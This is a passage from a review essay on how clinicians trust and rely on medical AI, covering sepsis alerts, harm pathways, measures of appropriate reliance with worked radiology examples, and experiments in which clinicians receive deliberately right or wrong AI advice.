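Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, describe a web of trust that connects patients, clinicians, AI and the health system. Their main point is that trust or distrust in one relationship affects the others. Doctors who think that a hospital bought a tool to cut costs may doubt the tool as well as the hospital. US malpractice law also matters because it protects doctors who follow the standard of care, which discourages them from using AI for more than confirmation. If AI became part of that standard, ignoring it could become the greater legal risk. When a doctor follows AI advice and the patient comes to harm, it is unclear whether the doctor, the developer or the hospital is at fault. A doctor who is reluctant to act on an alert may therefore be more worried about liability than about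 the software.

Sagona and colleagues also discuss AI's trust in humans, though they concede that AI cannot trust in the human sense. They mean that a model depends on people for data, labels and oversight, so "dependence" would be a clearer word.

Herzog, Blank and Stahl (2024), in *Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems*, look at how trust passes along such a web. A patient may trust the developer of a sepsis model only because the hospital does. This can go wrong if the hospital has misjudged the developer, or if it is right but cannot convince the patient, who has no means of checking. Herzog and colleagues recommend that the hospital explain enough about the developer for the patient to form some view of their own. Strange (2024) adds families, patient associations and civil society to the parties who negotiate trust. Adding parties makes the list more realistic but harder to predict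 anything from, and neither Sagona and colleagues nor Strange establishes which relationship matters most.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, begin with harm instead of trust. Their unit of analysis is the pathway by which an AI output enters care and affects it. The pathway has five stages, and the faulty sepsis update could pass through all of them:

1. *Upstream vulnerability*: the developers train the new version on too few elderly patients with lung disease.
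2. *AI behavior*: the model gives the man with the cough a low score, so no alert appears.
3. *Human and workflow response*: the nurse turns to other patients.
4. *Effect on care*: he gets antibiotics several hours late.
5. *Harm*: the infection damages his kidneys.

Each stage has a checkpoint with warning signs to monitor, people responsible and a response if something goes wrong. At the second stage, the hospital would track accuracy in each group of patients and restrict or withdraw a version that did badly. The pathway also covers harm from correct advice. For example, a model may find more true cases than the hospital's specialists can see, so all patients wait longer.

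Trust appears in this account only at the third stage. That makes the pathway easier to audit than a web of trust, because a hospital can count missed cases and delays without measuring how anyone feels about the software. But Sebin and Karaman Sebin chose their literature to support a thesis, without a systematic search, and nobody has yet tested their checkpoints prospectively in a hospital.

### Whether research looks mostly at individuals

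All these writers assume that most existing research is too narrow, and the figures from Jackson and colleagues seem to support this. Of the 45 studies in the review, 26 were surveys (including online experiments with patient cases), 17 were laboratory simulations, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Diagnosis was the task in 36 studies, and 29 used images or video. Doctors dominated the samples. Only three studies recruited nurses, who receive the sepsis alerts in San Diego, and only three tested large language models.

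However, the review's inclusion rules favored this result. Jackson and colleagues were looking for characteristics of clinicians and design features of the technology that affect decisions. They accepted only studies that had at least 30 decision-makers and that measured or manipulated some factor and tested its effect. In the last round of screening, they rejected 222 studies for having too few participants and 209 for testing no such factor. The Sepsis Watch interviews, with 15 clinicians, would have been too small to include, and Procter and colleagues' fieldwork did not test a factor in this way. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out a substantial body of qualitative and sociotechnical research. Their count is good evidence that researchers who measure clinicians' responses to AI seldom do so at work, but we cannot use it to estimate what share of all research on trust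 concerns individuals.

A second review with different rules, *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), covered 82 publications on health professionals' trust in AI, including theoretical ones. The reviewers judged that 66 ignored the social and technical system around the AI, while 16 treated trust as something that develops through relationships. Their rules probably also made the literature look narrower than it is, because they excluded papers on patients and papers on trust solely between people. One researcher did most of the screening. The reviewers also classified papers by how they defined trust, and a paper that defines trust as a clinician's attitude may still report on a whole hospital. So the premise is probably true, but neither 43 out of 45 nor 66 out of 82 is a fair measure of how far it holds.

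Jackson and colleagues want researchers to organize their next work around calibrated trust, which they call "appropriate trust". Piehl and colleagues ask who decides what is appropriate, and doubt that trustworthiness is a stable property of a system against which anyone could calibrate trust. Their doubt is partly justified for the sepsis alert, because its threshold reflects a choice about how many false alarms are acceptable for one early catch, and nurses and managers may choose differently. But the share of sepsis cases that the model misses at a given hospital this year is a matter of fact, whoever decides how many misses are acceptable. Calibration requires only that clinicians can be right or wrong about that share.

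### The sepsis alert at four units

Each unit of analysis calls for different data about the same alert, and leaves something out.

| Unit | Question | Data | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Do nurses act on correct alerts and set aside false ones? | Nurses' logged answers, matched with a later chart review of who had sepsis | Patients who triggered no alert, and rules that left the nurse no choice |
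| Deployed system | Did patients with sepsis get antibiotics sooner once the alert went live? | Treatment times and deaths before and after, or with and without the alert | Which part of the system made the difference, and whether another hospital would see the same |
| Institution | Who approves the threshold, tests updates and reads the vendor's notices? | Contracts, policies and committee minutes; surveys and interviews at many hospitals | Whether staff follow the policies, and whether patients do better as a result |
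| Patient | What do patients expect a hospital to tell them about the alert, and would they accept its use? | Interviews, surveys and choices between imagined kinds of care | Whether the alert was right, and the experience of patients who never knew of it |

The faulty update would look different in each kind of study. Researchers who analyzed the nurses' answers to alerts would find nothing wrong, because the missed patients produced no alerts to answer. Researchers who tracked treatment times could notice longer delays, but only if they looked separately at elderly patients with lung disease, since the average for all patients might hardly change. Even then, they would not know the cause. Someone studying the institution could find the unread notice in the IT department, but could not tell from it that anyone had been harmed. The patient could report his long wait and his opinion of the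 hospital, but nothing about the software.

A clinician's answers about AI might reflect trust or distrust of the organization that uses it. *The risk of trust* (Gibin, 2026) found that people judge the role of AI in breast cancer detection partly through their trust in the health care system and its organizations. If a survey asked only about the software, researchers could mistake distrust of a hospital for distrust of an algorithm.

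### The price of a wider unit

Wider units are harder to measure than individual clinicians. An experiment with two hundred nurses at one hospital provides two hundred observations about nurses but only one about hospitals. Harm is also difficult to count. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 safety reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm. The reports give no rate of harm because nobody knows how often people used those devices without incident. The reports also rarely separate the AI's part from faults in hardware, data transfer or use. These are good reasons to make modest claims about hospitals and systems, but they do not make an experiment with written cases better evidence about a hospital.

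A wider unit of study can also blur responsibility. If trust belongs to a whole network, everyone in it can point to someone else. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge this tension, since ethics usually holds individuals responsible while talk of systems emphasizes structures. Sebin and Karaman Sebin try to avoid the problem by assigning every stage of the pathway to someone, but they only partly succeed because each stage has more than one responsible party. For harm to patients, they list the safety or AI governance team, the system's owner and the developer, who could still disagree about which of them is responsible. A hospital would have to name one person who must act. Still, studying only the clinician does not make responsibility any clearer. It tends to leave the blame with the nurse, who was the last to see the screen and may have had neither the time to check the alert nor the authority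 to override it.

Finally, even when a study covers a whole system or institution, someone still has to accept or reject the AI's advice. Procter and colleagues' best evidence comes from such moments, when a radiologist looks at a mark and decides that it means nothing. Browne and colleagues themselves call studies of individual clinicians valuable. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of a language model's advice at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, which found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients at Kenyan clinics found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

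The review shows how much bad advice clinicians accepted, but is poorly suited to explaining why some accepted it and others did not, because the patients, clinicians and recommendations all differed. To find out why, researchers need to give many clinicians the same wrong advice about the same case, which they can't ethically do with real patients.

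## How reliance is measured, and at what level

Researchers use several measures to score responses in experiments that give many clinicians the same wrong advice. Two clinicians can score the same on one measure and very differently on another.

### Questionnaires, agreement and switching

The simplest way to measure reliance is to have participants use an AI and then rate their agreement with statements about how dependable it is. The resulting trust score measures an attitude, which predicts behavior only loosely. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a scale like this followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so differences in the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

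A questionnaire alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because the right score depends on how reliable the model is. Of the 45 clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 11 measured trust and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

The most common measure of action in those studies was the *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It is easy to collect but includes every case in which the clinician would have given the same answer without help. Campagner et al. (2026) analyzed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but how appropriately they relied on it varied.

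The *switching rate* leaves out those easy agreements. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the clinician changes to the AI's answer. To measure it, researchers have to ask for a decision, show the advice and ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, most of them with lay participants, and 20 used this procedure. Hospital software often gives its advice first. COMPOSER's alert, for example, reaches the nurse before she has recorded any opinion about sepsis. The order may affect the result. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, clinicians performed better when the AI's recommendation came before their own assessment.

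When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure how far the clinician moves toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 1,000 ml of fluid, the AI recommends 2,000 ml, and the doctor settles on 1,250 ml. The doctor has moved 250 ml towards the AI's figure, out of a gap of 1,000 ml, so the weight on advice is 0.25. A doctor who ignores the AI scores 0 and one who adopts its figure scores 1. If the doctor and the AI start with the same figure, the measure is undefined.

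Agreement, switching and weight on advice all measure how much clinicians rely on an AI, regardless of whether its advice was right.

### Two readers with the same switching rate

Suppose two radiologists each read the same 100 chest X-rays and decide whether the patient has pneumonia. They then see the AI's answer and can change their own. On their first reading, both radiologists are right about the same 70 X-rays. The AI is right about 80, including 58 of those 70. That leaves 12 cases where only the radiologists are right, 22 where only the AI is right, and 8 where neither is right. Because the answer is yes or no, each radiologist disagrees with the AI in 34 cases (12 + 22). In the 8 cases where neither is right, the AI's answer confirms the radiologist's mistake.

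Reader C accepts the AI's advice in 18 of the 22 cases where it would correct a mistake, and in 3 of the 12 where it would introduce one. Reader D accepts it in 11 of those 22 cases and 10 of those 12. Neither reader changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Reader C ends up right | Reader D ends up right | Someone who always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
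| Both | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the radiologist | 12 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 71 | 80 |

C and D each accepted the advice in 21 of the 34 disagreements, so both have a switching rate of 62%. Both also have an agreement rate of 87%. By these measures they rely on the AI equally, but C gets 14 more patients right than D.

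Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of rates that separates them. *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI was right:

relative AI reliance = cases where the clinician switched to the right advice / all cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI right

*Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the clinician was right and the AI was wrong:

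relative self-reliance = cases where the clinician kept the right answer / all cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong

Reader C scores 82% (18 of 22) on relative AI reliance and 75% (9 of 12) on relative self-reliance. Reader D scores 50% and 17%. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this approach.

Researchers need to measure both how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because a change in the software can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants switched to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed features of the case. But participants who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. A single combined score can hide such differences. In *When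 Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice, which they overrode 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

"Over-reliance" can also refer to different numbers. Reader C ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 11 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, so counting every such case gives 55%. Schemmer and colleagues' approach leaves out the 8 cases in which C had already made the same mistake, which gives 3 of 12, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides those 3 cases by all 34 disagreements, which gives 9%. The 25% figure comes closest to measuring over-reliance as accepting wrong advice that one could have rejected, since C's first answers show that C could get those 12 cases right. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which denominator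 each one used.

The two rates count all mistakes equally, although some are far more dangerous than others. They also require a known right answer and a record of the clinician's first opinion, and a hospital's log of alerts and responses contains neither. Raees and Papangelis add that most measures allow only for accepting or rejecting the advice. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient may get four paragraphs, use one and ignore the rest.

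### How much reliance is right

Someone who always followed the AI would get 80 X-rays right, 10 more than either radiologist working alone. Reader C gets 85 right with the AI's help, keeping 9 right answers by resisting wrong advice but missing 4 by rejecting right advice. Reader D keeps only 2 and misses 11, and would have done better to follow the AI every time. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) calls C's result *complementarity*, meaning that the clinician and the AI together do better than either would alone.

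Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu divide diagnostic cases into four zones, like the rows of the table: the clinician and the AI are both right, only the clinician is right, only the AI is right, or neither is right. The sizes of the zones determine how much reliance is appropriate.

When a radiologist cannot tell right advice from wrong, the effect of accepting more of it depends on which of them, the AI or the radiologist, is right more often when they disagree. In this example, both are right in 58 cases, only the AI is right in 22, and only the radiologist is right in 12. If the radiologist accepts the AI's advice in a random share *q* of disagreements, the expected number of right answers is 58 + 22*q* + 12(1 − *q*), or 70 + 10*q*, so accepting more advice improves the result. If the 22 and 12 were swapped, the expected number would be 80 − 10*q*, and accepting more advice would worsen it.

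With the original zones, accepting a random 62% of the advice would give about 76 right answers. Reader D accepted the same share but got only 71, so D did worse than chance at choosing which advice to accept. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of reliance from its quality for this reason. An intervention can raise accuracy just by getting people to accept more advice from a good model, without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

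The other factor is how far the errors overlap. A radiologist who is right in 70 cases and an AI that is right in 80 could produce very different zones:

| Overlap in errors | Both right | Only the radiologist | Only the AI | Neither | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| As in the example | 58 | 12 | 22 | 8 | 92 |
| As small as possible | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

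In the top row, the radiologist cannot improve on the AI, so following it every time is the best policy. In the bottom row, at least one of the two is right in every case, so a radiologist who could tell which would never make a mistake. A vendor's accuracy figures cannot show which row a hospital is in. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* gives a reason to expect that their errors overlap only partially: radiologists tend to err because they overlook something or are tired or distracted, whereas AI tends to err when a case differs from its training data or depends on context it lacks.

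It would be unfair, though, to expect radiologists in the original example to get all 92 right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people with the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the human's and the AI's predictions. If a radiologist knows only the two yes-or-no answers and the track records behind them, the best rule is to side with the AI in every disagreement, since it is right in 22 of the 34. This rule gets 80 cases right. Reader C must have used more information, such as how sure C felt or a detail in the patient's history. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which information about the patient's context improved professional radiologists' performance on average, while AI predictions did not. A study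 that withholds such context may therefore make clinicians look worse at judging advice than they would be at work.

### When the AI gets much better than the clinician

The right amount of reliance can change quickly. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a simulated panel of experts decides what to ask, orders tests and revises its ideas as results come in. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

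These percentages do not give the sizes of the four zones, because they do not show which cases the physician and the AI each got right. If their errors were independent, the AI would be equally likely to fail whether or not the physician did. Out of 100 very hard cases, both would then be right in about 30, only the physician in 6, only the AI in 53, and neither in 11. A physician with Reader C's rates, accepting 82% of right advice and resisting 75% of wrong advice, would get about 78 right. That is more than double the physician's unaided score, but 5 fewer than the AI gets alone. On the X-rays, a physician with the same rates would get 5 more right than the AI. To match the AI on the very hard cases while still resisting 75% of its wrong advice, the physician would have to accept about 91% of its right advice.

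The comparison also depends on which physicians are tested and what they can consult. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians without reference materials scored only 22%, so access to textbooks and web searches raised their score by 14 points. Park also mentions TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams, not to a generalist working alone. A specialist who could diagnose 70% of these cases would be right more often, and so should reject the AI's advice more often.

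The AI can change too. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that much of the system's gain came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that switched to a newer model could therefore change how much its doctors should rely on the system without changing anything they see on the screen. And because the cases were simulated, the study "did not establish patient outcomes" (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). It is strong evidence that generalists should defer to such a system more often on hard cases, but a hospital would need results from its own doctors and patients to know how much more often.

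### Clinicians within hospitals

All of these measures start with single decisions, which researchers then average over clinicians and sometimes over hospitals. The averaging can make a study look more informative than it is, because clinicians at the same hospital tend to respond to an AI in similar ways. They use the same software, follow the same rules and remember the same false alarms. After testing 49 nurses at one hospital, a researcher would learn more from a nurse at a different hospital than from a fiftieth nurse at the same one.

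Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ. It is the share of all the variation in clinicians' behavior that lies between hospitals. If ρ is 0, colleagues are no more alike than strangers, and if it is 1, everyone at a hospital behaves identically. With *m* clinicians at each hospital, the *design effect* is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of clinicians by the design effect gives the number of unrelated clinicians who would provide the same information about the average. Suppose a survey measures how often clinicians accept AI advice at 20 hospitals, with 50 clinicians at each and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,000 clinicians provide about as much information about the average as 170 unrelated clinicians.

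Recruiting more people at the same hospitals hardly helps. Doubling the survey to 2,000 clinicians would raise the equivalent number only from 170 to about 183, and adding still more at those hospitals could never raise it above 200. Spreading the original 1,000 clinicians over 100 hospitals, with 10 at each, would raise it to about 526.

The penalty is smaller or absent when researchers randomize clinicians *within* each hospital, for example by giving half of them explanations and half none. Both groups work in the same hospital, so its particular effects largely cancel out of the comparison. Such experiments are therefore an efficient way to study clinicians, but for the same reason they reveal little about hospitals.

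The same problem arises at the level of the individual clinician, whose decisions also resemble each other. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants partly for this reason. Ten radiologists reading 500 images each would provide many decisions but a poor basis for conclusions about radiologists in general. Individual differences can be large. Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* reports research led by Harvard Medical School in which AI affected radiologists differently and sometimes interfered with their performance. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that AI made no difference to anyone, or that it helped some radiologists and hindered others.

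A pooled average hides differences between hospitals in the same way. If ten radiologists at one hospital all behave like Reader C and ten at another all behave like Reader D, the twenty on average accept 66% of right advice, resist 46% of wrong advice and end up with 78 right answers. The averages would be the same if each hospital had five readers of each kind. Something about the hospitals, such as training or workload, probably matters in the first case, but there is no sign that it does in the second.

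Recording where each radiologist works would separate the two hospitals' results, but it would not explain why they differ, because the hospitals themselves differ in too many ways. To find out whether training was responsible, researchers would need many hospitals, some with the training and some without, preferably assigned at random. An online experiment that recruits widely cannot replace such a study if everyone sees the same cases, AI and instructions, because the researchers are then setting most of what a hospital would normally decide.

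A hospital can also affect the results without changing its clinicians' behavior. Suppose it installs an update without testing it, and the AI now misses 12 pneumonias that it used to catch and that Reader C misses too. Those cases move from "only the AI right" to "neither right", leaving 10 that only the AI gets right. Reader C still accepts 82% of right advice and resists 75% of wrong advice, but now diagnoses about 75 patients correctly instead of 85.

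## Experiments in which clinicians receive right and wrong AI advice

To study how wrong advice affects clinicians' decisions, researchers take old scans or written patient cases (vignettes), add advice they know to be right or wrong, and record what the clinicians decide.

In these experiments, clinicians who get wrong advice nearly always do worse than clinicians who get right advice. That alone does not show that the AI did harm, because the clinicians who got wrong advice might have made the same mistakes without it. To tell whether it did, researchers also need to know how clinicians perform without AI, which some of the best-known experiments did not measure.

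### Errors planted in scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as an AI's. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

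| Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Overall, with 30% of advice wrong | Overall, if 5% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |
| Someone who always copies the AI | 100% | 0% | 70% | 95% |

The first two columns of figures are the experiment's results, and the last two are calculated from them. The drop with wrong advice is very steep, even for the most experienced group. But the figures of about 80% are for radiologists given right advice, not radiologists working alone. Nobody read the mammograms without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves, and we can't properly measure over-reliance.

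The radiologists also often under-relied on the AI, which usually gets less attention than over-reliance. Even when the AI suggested the right category, they chose a different one about a fifth of the time, though some of these choices may have been reasonable disagreements about a graded scale. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases and the radiologists behaved the same way, most of their mistakes would come from not following correct advice.

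In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The AI clearly made some readers worse than they were alone, although each group's result comes from only a few people.

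An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from England's health service read 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be different in a clinic. The result still matters for software like the San Diego sepsis alert, which by design does not fire in some cases of sepsis.

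### Errors planted in written cases

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured both the benefit of an ordinary model and the harm of a bad one. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination.

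The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on two vignettes without AI. They saw predictions from a standard model on three other vignettes, and from a systematically biased model on three more. Among clinicians who saw predictions without explanations, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5).

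Standard predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points, and biased ones lowered it by 11.3, about four times as much. If a share *p* of a hospital's patients got biased predictions and the rest got standard ones, the average change in accuracy would be 2.9(1 − *p*) − 11.3*p*. This is zero when *p* is about 0.2, so average accuracy would rise if fewer than about one patient in five got a biased prediction. But a systematic bias tends to affect the same kind of patient every time, so accuracy could fall by 11 points for a small group while rising by 3 for everyone else. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be biased with respect to patients' demographics.

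Chatbots raise the further question of whether doctors will choose to consult them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly selected half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

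Three doctors scored the answers for reasoning as well as diagnosis, without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. This gap is averaged over all six vignettes, so if scores fell only on the three with errors, they fell by an average of about 28 points on those three.

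However, both groups had AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. If similar physicians without AI would have scored 75%, flawed advice lowered scores by less than 2 points and good advice raised them by about 10. If they would have scored 85%, flawed advice lowered scores by almost 12 points and good advice added nothing. The trial also cannot show that training fails to protect physicians, because all of them had taken the course.

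Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, show how much the missing group can matter. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with chatbots playing patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest it ran unseen, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

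When the assistant was wrong and the doctors could see its suggestion, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. That figure alone overstates over-reliance, because doctors who could not see the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the case misled people and software alike. With so few cases, the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the right diagnosis in a list of up to three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors working without it could not look anything up, which favored the assistant in the comparison, and at least one author is affiliated with its maker, Medsys AI.

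### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan and colleagues object to Qazi's trial for a different reason. They argue that wrong information from a human colleague does similar harm. If so, the trial measured how doctors respond to bad advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for that response.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. However, Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians with a low opinion of AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person.

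The objection is a good argument against blaming the machine for clinicians' deference, but it is weaker as reassurance about AI. Even if clinicians deferred to AI only as often as to colleagues, deferring to AI would do more damage, because a faulty model can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, while a colleague who misreads a scan misleads only the few people who ask her.

### Right advice that clinicians do not use

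Under-reliance is harder to spot than over-reliance because it shows up only as a lack of improvement. The most cited example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), randomized 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to work through complex vignettes with either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The study is now mainly of historical interest because later models have far surpassed GPT-4.

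Physicians' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so any benefit was modest at most. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so physicians would have done much better by submitting its answers.

The trial did not establish that the physicians rejected good advice. Goh and colleagues suggest that some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and that others may have written poor prompts. Only dismissing correct suggestions counts as under-reliance, because a physician who writes a poor prompt may never see the right answer.

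Qazi's trial had no group working without a chatbot, but Goh's control group provides a rough comparison. The two trials scored similar aspects of reasoning, and Goh's physicians without a chatbot scored 74%, almost the same as the 73.3% for Qazi's physicians with flawed advice. The flawed advice may therefore have only cancelled out the benefit of the good advice. But the physicians, vignettes and time limits differed between the trials, so this is only a guess.

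Later trials have been more favorable to chatbots. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave half of 92 physicians access to GPT-4 while they decided how to care for patients in five cases. Cusacovich and colleagues reviewed the evidence since Goh's trial and report a modest improvement on tasks of this kind. In their own simulation, they found a larger improvement for diagnosis. So we should not conclude from Goh's trial that chatbots generally do not help doctors.

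Studies that record a first opinion before showing the advice can identify under-reliance directly. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors judged images of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 8% of all decisions, right advice led the doctors to change a wrong answer to a right one. In 16%, their final answer was wrong even though the AI had given the right one.

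Doctors diagnosing ear problems took advice much more readily. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first gave a different answer from the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and switched to its answer in 395 of those 499. Overall, they corrected 384 wrong answers and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had given the same right answer as the clinician, so its recommendation cannot explain the change. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, and comparing answers before and after advice will attribute some of these changes to the AI.

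### How radiologists weigh a prediction

The chest X-ray experiments by Agarwal and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation of why good advice can fail to help. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that provide remote readings to US hospitals. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality with and without seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

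The radiologists used the AI's advice, since their estimates moved toward the AI's. Their accuracy rose when the AI was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. It also rose when the radiologists were unsure and fell when they were confident. More information should never make a good reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's advice and their own judgment badly.

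Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a formula that uses odds. If a radiologist thinks pneumonia is 75% likely, the odds are 3 to 1. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The "strength" is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. They use "automation bias" only for the opposite case, a narrower meaning than usual.

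The radiologists in the experiment showed automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also wrongly treated those predictions as independent of their own opinions, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts with odds of 3 to 1 because of a shadow on the lung. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4, but most of that comes from the same shadow, and the new information is worth only a factor of 1.5. The correct odds are 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A radiologist who counted the shadow twice would get 12 to 1, or 92%. One who also gave the AI only half its weight (*b* = 0.5) would multiply by 2, the square root of 4, and get 6 to 1, or 86%, which is still too confident despite the underweighting.

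Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone can shrink the benefit of AI but cannot turn it into a loss. Some diagnoses get worse because of double counting. Because radiologists make both mistakes, they calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists combined the information properly, many more cases would go to radiologists who see the prediction. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found automation neglect in another experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice.

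A low opinion of the AI does not seem to explain why the radiologists neglected its advice. Before the experiment, they learned how the AI had performed against other radiologists and saw 50 examples of its output. Only 16% said afterward that they thought it inaccurate. From a questionnaire alone, a researcher might have concluded that the radiologists trusted the AI enough, even though they gave it too little weight in their estimates.

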